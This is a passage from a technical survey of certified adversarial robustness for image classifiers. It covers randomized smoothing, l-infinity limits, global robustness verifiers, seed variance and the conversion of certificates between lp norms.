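- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the two networks with one. They first trained it to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify noisy images directly. Certification with 100,000 copies took 1 minute 41 seconds per image. Their rerun of the two-network method took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000 copies.
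- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that the denoiser misjudges the noise and so returns images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They adjusted the random noise to make the classifier's error as large as possible, denoised the result, and trained the classifier on it.

| ImageNet results | Test images | Noisy copies | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
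|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The bottom row has the highest figures but the smallest sample. A result of 74 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 82%. Both test sets and classifiers vary between papers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, another method from 2025, used 250 images. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5, ten points below the original figure. Hedayatnia and colleagues got 62% for the same method, 68% after training the classifier on ordinary denoised images, and 74% with their own training.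 Comparing these three results is more informative than comparing results from different papers, though the difference between 68% and 74% is only six images.

All of these figures use the best noise level for each radius, so they overstate the performance of a deployed system, which has to use a single level. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the 2022 method with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 but nothing at radius 2, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 copies is 1.60. With σ = 1, it certified 24.0% at radius 2 but only 47.8% at radius 0.5.

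Choosing σ separately for each image could avoid this trade-off. But the proof compares clouds of the same width, and an attacker might change the image so that the program picks a different σ. Sun and colleagues use two smoothed classifiers to address this. One picks σ and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius, and the other classifies the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error rates add up. After fine-tuning the classifier, they certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2 with a single system. It doesn't beat either fixed level at that level's best radius, but it covers the whole range. They also formalised their proofs in Lean.

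### Fewer evaluations

Running a network ten thousand times per image is too slow for many uses. Some methods use fewer runs on easy images, but *RRISE* (2026) notes that they still have to run the network on noisy copies while the system is in use.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) goes further by predicting the effect of the noise. The method treats all but the last layer as linear near the image, works out how noise would spread the class scores, and draws samples from an approximation of the resulting class probabilities. Sampling these few numbers is much faster than running the network again, up to 494 times faster on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that the formal guarantee still holds. However, their confidence bound describes samples from the approximation, so it holds for the real vote only if the approximation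 is accurate or errs on the safe side. The approximation uses the gradient at the image, so for a network that rounds its input, as in Goodfellow's example, the method would predict that noise has almost no effect.

The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) need only one run of the network. They limit the average error over many inputs, and the paper acknowledges that they give no guarantee for individual images.

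### Why l-infinity is harder

The usual l-infinity benchmarks allow each of an image's d numbers to change by up to ε, so the total change can have an l2 length of up to ε√d. For ε = 8/255, that is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 noisy copies would require noise of at least σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, even if every copy got the same answer.

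Normal noise is a natural fit for l2, so a different kind of noise might have done better for l-infinity. Three papers from 2020 found that it can't do much better in high dimensions:

- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that gives lp robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, with p above 2. On 99% of the pixels, its variance must be at least of the order of d^(1−2/p) × ε²(1 − γ)/γ², where γ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes. For l-infinity, the exponent is 1, so an image with 16 times as many pixels needs about four times as much noise.
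- Aounon Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), studied noise drawn independently and from the same distribution for each pixel. The largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2−1/p), or 1/√d for l-infinity. Normal noise already achieves this rate, so other distributions can improve on it only by a constant factor.
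- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found the same 1/√d limit for any smoothing method that uses only how often each label appears.

The last result does not rule out methods that use more information about the base classifier. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, but its certificates are for l2.

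Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise must eventually overwhelm the image as resolution rises. That conclusion depends on how much noise an image can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image of the same scene stays recognisable under heavier noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide image with a quarter of the noise. If the larger image contained no extra detail, this reduction would exactly offset the additional noise that the theorems require.

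On CIFAR-10, how randomized smoothing compares with Kaulen's networks depends on the size of the change. An l-infinity change of 2/255 has an l2 length of at most 0.43, so a certificate at an l2 radius of 0.5 covers it. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at that radius, about the same as the 66.04% that Kaulen's network, trained with interval bounds, reached at 2/255. The smoothed classifier, however, had the advantage of pretraining on a much larger set of photographs. At 8/255, the required l2 radius is about 1.74. None of the smoothing methods that Sun and colleagues compared certified more than 9% of the images at 1.75, while Kaulen's network for 8/255 reached 35.49%.

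## From single inputs to the whole network

Every certificate so far concerns a single input. When Konstantin Kaulen's network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10, the verifier had proved that the network correctly classifies every point in small regions around 6,604 of the 10,000 test images. It had proved nothing about the rest of the input space. Users will give the network new images, so they need to know what the test result implies for those.

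### What a test set implies for new inputs

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose that inputs come from a fixed source, and that an attacker can add any change of size up to ε to each one, chosen by any method. The network's accuracy on the altered inputs is then at least its certified accuracy on the source, meaning the probability that a fresh, unaltered input is both classified correctly and certified at ε. The proof follows one such input, x:

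1. The network classifies x correctly and has a certificate there.
2. The attacker changes x to x′. The certificate covers x′, so the network's answer stays the same.
3. The true label of x′ is the same as the true label of x, by assumption.
4. The answer is therefore still correct.

Every input that counts towards certified accuracy stays correct under attack, and the other inputs can only add to the total.

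The theorem has two conditions. Inputs with different true labels must lie at least 2ε apart, and no change of size up to ε may alter the true label of an input from the source. The second condition implies the first, because if two inputs with different labels were closer than 2ε, the point halfway between them would need both labels. The second condition seems safe for faint pixel noise, and Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets are separated in this way. It would fail if ε were large enough to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7.

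The theorem assumes an attacker who alters inputs but doesn't choose them. An attacker who can search for a photograph that the network already gets wrong doesn't need to alter it. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where users send the network different kinds of images from those in the test set.

A test set only estimates the certified accuracy of the source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error: for n independent inputs, the chance that the measured share differs from the true one by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

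t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 10,000 test inputs, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true figure for Kaulen's network should lie between 64.7% and 67.4%. With 100 inputs, the margin is 13.6 points. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the measured rate, and methods that do can give narrower ranges.

The calculation assumes that the developer settled on the network before seeing the test inputs. Tuning on the test images breaks this assumption, and Kaulen and colleagues found that such tuning is common.

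### How much the random seed matters

Hoeffding's margin applies to one trained network. Comparing training methods introduces another source of variation, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, that are fixed by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

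The ten networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at an l-infinity radius of 0.007, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The choice of images can't explain this spread, since all ten networks were tested on the same ones. Networks that had more certificates on the first 50 images also tended to have more on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966.

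The choice of radius explains part of the variation between seeds. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that can be certified to a radius just 0.001 larger than average gains about 30 percentage points. A different seed may therefore change the typical certified radius by only around 15% but greatly change the share certified at a fixed radius.

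Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in images of Mars, but the evidence that seeds matter is much weaker for these networks. The standard deviation was 11.8 points at one radius and between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the other five. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the correlation between the two halves of the test set fell as low as 0.31.

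In 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt, Le and Cao found that the best improvements were 2 to 10 points and that no paper gave confidence intervals. They conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it used small, four-layer networks with ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers concern methods designed to make robustness provable. With ordinary training, a certificate depends heavily on how many ReLUs happen to be undecided. Le and Cao also don't separate time-outs from counterexamples, so some of their networks may be harder to verify rather than less robust. Certified training could reduce both effects, but they didn't test it. Still, an improvement of two or three points from one run per method is weak evidence that one method is better.

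The seed does not affect whether a certificate for a particular network is valid. A developer can train ten networks and deploy the best one, provided they then measure it on fresh images.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

No classifier that gives more than one answer can be locally robust at every possible input, so a proof of robustness everywhere cannot replace a test set. Suppose the network classifies one input as "cat" and another as "dog", and we move from the first to the second in steps smaller than ε. The answer must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step are within ε of each other, so the network is not locally robust at either.

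The region where local robustness fails can be large. In the two-pixel classifier, an l-infinity change of size ε can move the margin by 3ε. If altered pixels may go slightly outside the valid range, local robustness at ε = 0.1 fails wherever the margin is between −0.3 and 0.3, a band that contains 30% of all possible two-pixel images. A global definition of robustness therefore has to make an exception for inputs near the boundary.

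### Abstaining near the boundary

One solution is to let the classifier decline to answer, as the GloRo networks described earlier do when the margin is too small for their Lipschitz constant. Any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, are then guaranteed to get the same answer unless one of them gets "not certified".

Mangal and colleagues prove that when an input to a deployed system passes the check, the network gives it the same answer it would have given the original, even if an attacker altered the input by up to ε. This holds because the certificate covers everything within ε of the received input, including the original. The guarantee needs no test set and no assumption about where inputs come from, though the answer may still be wrong.

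However, an attacker can make the system abstain. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.06, the check passes if the margin is above 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. The image has a margin of 0.3, which an attacker can reduce to 0.12, so the system abstains. The system is guaranteed to answer under attack only if the image's original margin is above 0.36, which corresponds to a certified radius of 2ε.

The same rule applies to any check based on a global Lipschitz constant, so we can calculate how it would affect LipNeXt's accuracy. Without extra training images, the 64-million-parameter version had a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255 and 59.2% at twice that radius. If it abstained whenever it couldn't certify 36/255, it would answer at least 59.2% of the images correctly under attack. On the 12% certified at the smaller radius but not the larger one, an attacker might force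 it to abstain but could not make it give a wrong answer.

The check has to run on every input, and Mangal and colleagues argue that only Lipschitz-based methods are currently fast enough. Verifiers for ordinary networks could take five minutes per input, and even then could not decide a fifth of the cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

### Requiring robustness only above a confidence level

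Another solution is to leave the network as it is and require robustness only where it is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define a network as globally robust for a threshold κ if

for all x and x′ within ε of each other: if conf(x) > κ, then F(x) = F(x′).

Here conf(x) is the largest probability that the softmax function computes from the scores. With two classes and a margin m, conf(x) equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)). For the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.1, every input with a margin above 0.3 is robust, so the property holds for κ = 57%.

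Neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, one for x and one for x′. It also has to approximate the softmax, because the underlying solver handles only functions made of straight pieces. With n classes, the approximation can underestimate the confidence by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small constant. This is zero for two classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove robustness above 90% confidence with five classes, the verifier therefore has to prove it above about 57% for the approximated network.

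Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of data about people, such as credit applicants and law students. Each robustness query took up to about a minute. The credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 70%, and the verifier proved it robust above 75%. The other three networks passed at thresholds above 50%.

A low threshold doesn't necessarily mean a network is more robust. Doubling both scores of the two-pixel classifier leaves every answer unchanged but raises its threshold from 57% to 65%. A network that gave every input the same answer would pass at any threshold. The threshold is informative only together with the share of real inputs that exceed it.

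### Differential zonotopes

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, June 2026), from an overlapping team, proposes a faster verifier and a weaker definition. The two answers must agree only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose a few altered pixels change the answer from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the earlier definition but not the new one. The new definition suits a system that rejects answers below 80% anyway, so it is closely related to abstention. In the two-pixel case, it halves the required margin to 0.15, because an attacker has to cross the uncertain band on both sides of the boundary.

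The verifier uses zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move by limited amounts. Bounding each copy of the network separately and then subtracting gives loose bounds on their difference. In one example, two copies of a small network receive the same input, so their difference is always zero, but separate bounds at an undecided neuron allow a difference from −1 to 1. The new method passes a third zonotope through the network to bound the difference itself, and gets exactly zero. If the final bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

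With a limit of two hours, the tool proved robustness for networks with up to 500 ReLUs. All of the following results are for ε = 0.001:

- For a particle classifier used at CERN, with 80 ReLUs, the original property took 0.7 seconds to prove at 90% confidence. At 80% the tool timed out, but it proved the weaker property in 58 seconds.
- For an ACAS Xu aircraft network with 300 ReLUs, the original property took nearly two hours at 70% confidence and three minutes at 99%. These proofs cover only a slice of the input space, in which three of the five inputs can barely vary.
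- For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, with 500 ReLUs, the original property took 1.4 seconds at 60% confidence. The proof covers the entire input range.

The activity network was quick to verify despite its size, perhaps because its developers penalized large weights during training, which tends to make verification easier. The result was sensitive to ε. At ε = 0.01, the tool could prove the original property only at 99% confidence, and it found a counterexample to the weaker one at 60%.

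### The smallest safe margin

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) compute the threshold instead of asking the user for one. Their minimal globally robust bound is the smallest margin such that, for every input whose winning score leads by at least that much, no allowed change can alter the answer. For the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.3.

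Their program, VHAGaR, encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and searches for the input with the largest margin that still fails. An attack supplies initial failing inputs, which set a lower limit on the bound, while the solver gradually reduces the upper limit. The user can stop at any time and keep the interval between the two limits. The table shows results for MNIST networks with a three-hour time limit. The margins are averaged over pairs of classes and given as percentages of the largest margin the network can produce on any input.

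| Network | Neurons | l-infinity change | Smallest safe margin | Largest margin in the dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57% to 58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| Same network | 100 | 0.1 | 80% to 81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| Convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23% to 44% | 30% | 180 |
| Larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |

The second row is nearly exact but has little practical use. The safe margin is larger than the margin on any image in the dataset, so the guarantee typically covers none of them. VHAGaR considers every combination of pixel values, most of which look like noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen searched only the 70,000 images in the dataset, they found failures up to a margin of 42%, about half the global figure. They point out that restricting the proof to meaningful images would require a formal description of such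 images, which generally doesn't exist.

VHAGaR also handles other kinds of change, and which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the kind chosen. For brightness increases of up to 0.25, the safe margin was 21% to 23% for the larger convolutional network and 29% to 31% for the smaller one, which makes the larger one look more robust. For arbitrary changes inside a square up to nine pixels wide, the margin was 61% for the larger network and 36% for the smaller one, which reverses the comparison. A global bound therefore still depends on the perturbation set, even though it doesn't depend on a test input.

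### Relational branch and bound

The method applied to the largest networks in these comparisons proves a different property. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a chosen output can change by more than δ when the input changes by up to ε. This property constrains the predicted class indirectly. If no score can change by more than δ, the difference between two scores can't change by more than 2δ, so any input whose top score leads the next by more than 2δ keeps its predicted class.

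Their tool, SABRE, first runs an existing verifier that bounds the differences between the two copies. If this fails, SABRE chooses a neuron and splits the problem by which copy gives it the larger input. Ordinary branch and bound splits by whether the neuron is active. The new splits resolved 204 problems that the existing verifier could not, bringing the total to 319 out of 817. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, ordinary splits resolved 28 or 31 extra problems, depending on the variant, while SABRE's splits resolved 23.

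The image networks had up to 9,518 neurons, but the proofs covered only inputs close to individual images, with no pixel more than 12/256 from its original value. These proofs are closer to local robustness results than to guarantees about the whole input space.

| Method | Property | Largest network | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention with a Lipschitz bound | No conflicting answers within ε | 2 billion parameters, purpose-built | One run per input |
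| Confidence threshold, 2024 | Confident answers don't change | 50 neurons | Up to about a minute |
| VHAGaR | Smallest safe margin | 2,077 neurons | Seconds to three hours |
| Differential zonotopes | No change between confident answers | 500 ReLUs | 0.7 seconds to nearly two hours |
| SABRE | Limited change in one output | 9,518 neurons, in small boxes | Limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours |

### Probabilistic guarantees

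Sampling avoids having to reason about every input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe gRoMA, a tool that draws inputs from a region and estimates the probability that a small change will alter the output by more than a stated amount. They adapted the idea to their own problem by drawing 70,000 random inputs, finding the largest margin at which each one fails, and taking the average.

For the 2,077-neuron network and l-infinity changes of 0.05, this took about 20 seconds and gave 1.4%, with a statistical error of 0.02 percentage points. The proven safe margin is 25%. The figures differ because the first describes an average random input and the second describes the worst input, so it would be a serious mistake to use 1.4% as a safe margin.

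Certified accuracy with a Hoeffding margin is also a probabilistic guarantee about the whole network. It covers the worst change to each sampled input, and the samples are real images rather than noise. It can be computed for any network if a verifier can handle a few thousand inputs on it, including networks far larger than those VHAGaR or differential zonotopes have handled.

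## What a certificate for one norm says about another

Researchers usually state certified accuracy for one norm at a time, most often l-infinity or l2, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that norm. Someone who can't shift every pixel slightly may be able to change a few pixels a lot. A certificate for one norm also guarantees robustness within some radius in other norms without further proof, and the geometry of the norm balls determines that radius.

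### Converting a radius

To use a certificate with radius r_p in the lp norm against an attacker with a limit in another norm, lq, we need the radius r_q of the largest lq ball that fits inside the certified lp ball. For an input of d numbers and p smaller than q, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) × ‖δ‖_q.

The first two sizes are equal when the change affects a single number. The last two are equal when it spreads evenly over all d numbers. Two rules follow:

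- From a higher norm to a lower one, such as l-infinity to l2, the certified radius stays the same.
- From a lower norm to a higher one, the radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/p − 1/q). This is √d from l2 to l-infinity or from l1 to l2, and d from l1 to l-infinity.

A certified radius r_p in the ℓp norm implies a certified radius r_q = min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) × r_p in the ℓq norm, where d is the input dimension. This agrees with a theorem by Cullen and colleagues. Because the converted radius still holds when an attacker switches norms, their claim that switching can negate any certificate goes too far.

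However, the converted radius is often tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers a cube whose corners are 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74 from the image in l2 distance. But the guaranteed l2 radius is only 8/255, or 0.031, because changing a single number by nine levels (9/255) moves the image outside the cube.

| Certificate on CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed in l-infinity | Guaranteed in l2 | Guaranteed in l1 |
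|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l1, 1 | 0.08 levels | 0.018 | 1 |

For inputs with 150,528 values, as on ImageNet, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1/388, or about two-thirds of a grey level. If the attacker can only use whole grey levels, the original is the only image within that distance. This is also why smoothing's certified l-infinity radii stay small, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

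The formula holds for any classifier, so a particular network could be more robust than the formula guarantees. But attacks suggest that the weaker guarantee often reflects a real weakness. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports that a network adversarially trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255 was easy to fool with l2 changes of √d × 8/255. The l2 attacker is much stronger, although the paper describes the two kinds of change as only slightly different. On CIFAR-10, the l2 ball contains the whole l-infinity cube and also allows turning one pixel from black to white, which has an l2 length of √3, or 1.73.

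### Exact proofs that rank classifiers in opposite orders

Changing the norm can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the paired norm of the weights, as in the section on Lipschitz bounds. Suppose classifiers A and B each take four numbers as input. At some input, A has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and a margin of 2, while B has weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and a margin of 1.5.

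| Norm of the change | Distance to A's boundary | Distance to B's boundary | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | B |
| l2 | 2/2 = 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | A |
| l1 | 2/1 = 2 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | A |

An l-infinity attacker can lower all four numbers at once. All four changes affect A, but only the change to the first number affects B. These distances are exact, so no better verifier could remove the disagreement.

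The same two classifiers show that the conversion formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier. A's l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1/√4 = 0.5, and B's l-infinity radius of 0.75 guarantees an l2 radius of 0.75. In both cases, the classifier's radius is exactly the guaranteed one.

The ranking of trained networks by robustness can also reverse when the norm changes. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested small convolutional networks that they had trained with Wong and Kolter's method for either l-infinity or l2. Each network's true robust error on 1,000 test images lies between the share whose classification an attack changed and the share that the verifiers could not certify.

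| Images | Norm and radius | Error of network trained for l-infinity | Error of network trained for l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | l-infinity, 0.1 | 32.4% | 66.7% to 86.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | l2, 0.3 | 30.5% to 99.2% | 15.9% to 19.9% |
| German traffic signs | l-infinity, 4/255 | 36.1% to 36.6% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| German traffic signs | l2, 0.2 | 41.1% to 77.7% | 30.8% to 35.3% |

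The ranges in each row don't overlap, so the order is certain for these images, and it reverses on both datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the l2 ranges overlap, so they don't determine the order in l2.

### The space between two balls

An operator worried about two norms can ask for a certificate in each. Together the certificates cover the union of the two balls, and they also guarantee some robustness in the norms between l1 and l-infinity. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, Croce and Hein used an l1 radius of 1 and an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Converted separately, the l-infinity certificate gives an l2 radius of 0.1 and the l1 certificate gives 1/28, or about 0.036.

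Using both facts together helps only a little. A change outside both balls must move some pixel by more than b and have a total size of more than a. The shortest way to do this in l2 is to move one pixel by b and spread the rest evenly over the others, which gives

√(b² + (a − b)²/(d − 1)) = 0.105.

For a linear classifier, the guarantee is three times larger. If the margin is m, the argument runs as follows:

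1. The l1 certificate means that no weight is larger than m/a in absolute value.
2. The l-infinity certificate means that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most m/b.
3. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights, and therefore at most m²/(ab).
4. The l2 radius, which is m divided by the square root of that sum, is at least √(ab).

For MNIST this is √0.1, or 0.316. For the CIFAR-10 radii that Croce and Hein chose, a = 2 and b = 2/255, it is 0.125, compared with 0.037 from the union alone. The radius no longer depends on the number of pixels. A flat boundary can't enter the space between the two balls without cutting through one of them, so the certificates cover the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both. Croce and Hein's theorem gives the exact radius for every lp norm, which for l2 is slightly above √(ab) when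 a/b is not a whole number.

A deep network's decision boundary can bend into the space outside both norm balls but inside their convex hull. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes an attacker who exploits this by using part of each norm's budget. With half of each MNIST budget, the attacker could change one pixel by 0.5 and then every pixel by 0.05. The combined perturbation has an l-infinity size of 0.55 and an l1 size of 39.7, far outside both balls but still inside the hull. On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against both norms, mixing the attacks lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh interpret the small drop as a sign that the network is close to linear near the data, but this evidence from one network does not prove that the convex hull is safe.

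Croce and Hein's proof therefore applies only where the network is linear. A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU changes state, so they measure the image's distance to the nearest such change and to the boundary between classes. In ordinary networks, some ReLUs change state very close to the image, so Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty that pushes both the state changes and the class boundary away from the training images in l1 and l-infinity. The theorem then covers the norms in between. The penalty also makes the networks easier to certify with other verifiers, which produced the certificates below. An image counted as certified only if it passed in l1, l2 and l-infinity.

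| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, MMR-Universal | Certified in all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 97.0% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 81.4% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 93.2% | 84.0% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 53.0% | 35.4% |

The other networks in the comparison reached at most 19% on this measure, and most scored close to zero. On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal lost 24 points of clean accuracy, but protecting against several norms accounts for only part of that loss. Wong and Kolter's training for l-infinity alone reduced clean accuracy to 61.1%.

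### Smoothing for more than one norm

Smoothing with normal noise certifies an l2 ball, and the conversion rule gives the same radius in l1. Uniform noise works better for l1, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) runs the vote twice, once with each kind of noise. If the two votes agree, the combined classifier gives that answer and takes the larger radius in each norm; otherwise it abstains.

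In one CIFAR-10 test, this raised the average certified l1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the l2 average at 0.742. Clean accuracy rose by about one point, to 60.3%. The gain is modest and requires a second set of noisy copies. The larger radius guarantees the answer of only one of the two votes, so an attack within that radius may make the votes disagree and force the system to abstain.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) certifies a larger region using only Gaussian noise. The standard proof uses only the winning class's share of the vote, so it has to allow for a boundary in any direction. The paper also estimates the gradient of that share, which shows the direction in which the share falls fastest. This changes the certified set from a ball to a convex region that extends further in other directions. The paper computes l1, l2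 and l-infinity radii from this region. The l2 radius barely grows, because it depends on the worst direction, but the l1 radius grows substantially.

They also prove that all the higher derivatives at a single point would determine the smoothed classifier completely, so the limits on smoothing in high dimensions don't apply to methods that use this information. In practice they used only the first derivative, and even that required new estimators to keep the number of noisy copies manageable.

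### Certified training for several norms

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), Jiang, Cheung and Singh adapted SABR, the training method that propagates intervals from a small box around a damaging change. They present their framework, CURE, as the first deterministic one for several norms, although MMR-Universal had the same aim in 2019. For each training image, CURE applies SABR once for l-infinity and once for l2, and trains on the larger loss. It adds a penalty when the bounds for the two norms differ on images it can already certify. It also mixes in updates from ordinary training when their direction is similar to that of its own updates.

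The next table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which α,β-CROWN certified. The fine-tuned network started from one trained for l-infinity.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, l-infinity 8/255 | Certified, l2 0.5 | Certified, l1 1.0 | Certified in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
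| CURE from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The l2 network's score of zero in l-infinity is consistent with the conversion rule, which guarantees its 56.5% only up to 2.3/255. Some of the other low figures may be due as much to the verifier as to the network.

Training from scratch with CURE lost only two points of clean accuracy compared with the l-infinity network, but 29 compared with the l2 network. Most of the 29-point loss therefore comes from requiring l-infinity robustness at 8/255. Fine-tuning certified three more points in all three norms but lost another nine points of clean accuracy.

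At smaller radii (2/255, 0.25 and 0.5), the l-infinity network was already certified in all three norms on 60.3% of the images. CURE reached 61.2%, a difference of nine images, and lost three points of clean accuracy. But at the same radii on CIFAR-100, CURE raised the certified share from 14.8% to 30.4% without losing clean accuracy, so the benefit doesn't depend on the radius alone.

CURE never trains on l1 perturbations, and its l2 training uses a box in place of the l2 ball. Jiang and colleagues explain that l1 certification still gives looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature tools.

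### When robustness in one norm rules out another

Better training may not be able to remove the trade-off entirely. Tramèr and Boneh studied a simple artificial dataset, which Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had introduced, and proved that no classifier can resist both small l-infinity and small l1 changes on it. Each input has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

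- One strong feature equals y with some fixed probability of at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a normal random number with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

One weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but together they reveal a lot. With d = 3,072 and α = 3, the mean is only 0.054 from zero, yet the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The l-infinity attacker may change every feature by 2η, here about 0.11, and the l1 attacker may make changes totalling 2. The conflict arises as follows:

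1. The l-infinity attacker takes an input with label +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of label −1, while the strong feature still looks like that of label +1.
2. The l1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and reverses the sign of the strong feature, which costs exactly 2. The strong feature now looks like that of label +1, while the weak features still look like those of label −1.
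3. The two altered inputs have the same probability distribution, but the right answers are opposite. The classifier's error rates on the two must therefore add up to at least 100%.
4. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

A classifier that ignored its input and always answered +1 would do equally well. The result comes from the data, so more training or a better architecture can't change it. However, Tramèr and Boneh caution that this dataset doesn't show that the same conflict is inevitable for real images, which are far more complex.

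*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes a milder conflict, in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 2, the most robust boundary in l2 is the sphere halfway between them, 0.5 from each class. In 3,072 dimensions, the most robust boundary in l-infinity comes within an l2 distance of 0.031 of the inner sphere, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. No boundary is therefore the most robust in both norms, though one that is slightly less robust in each might still be adequate.

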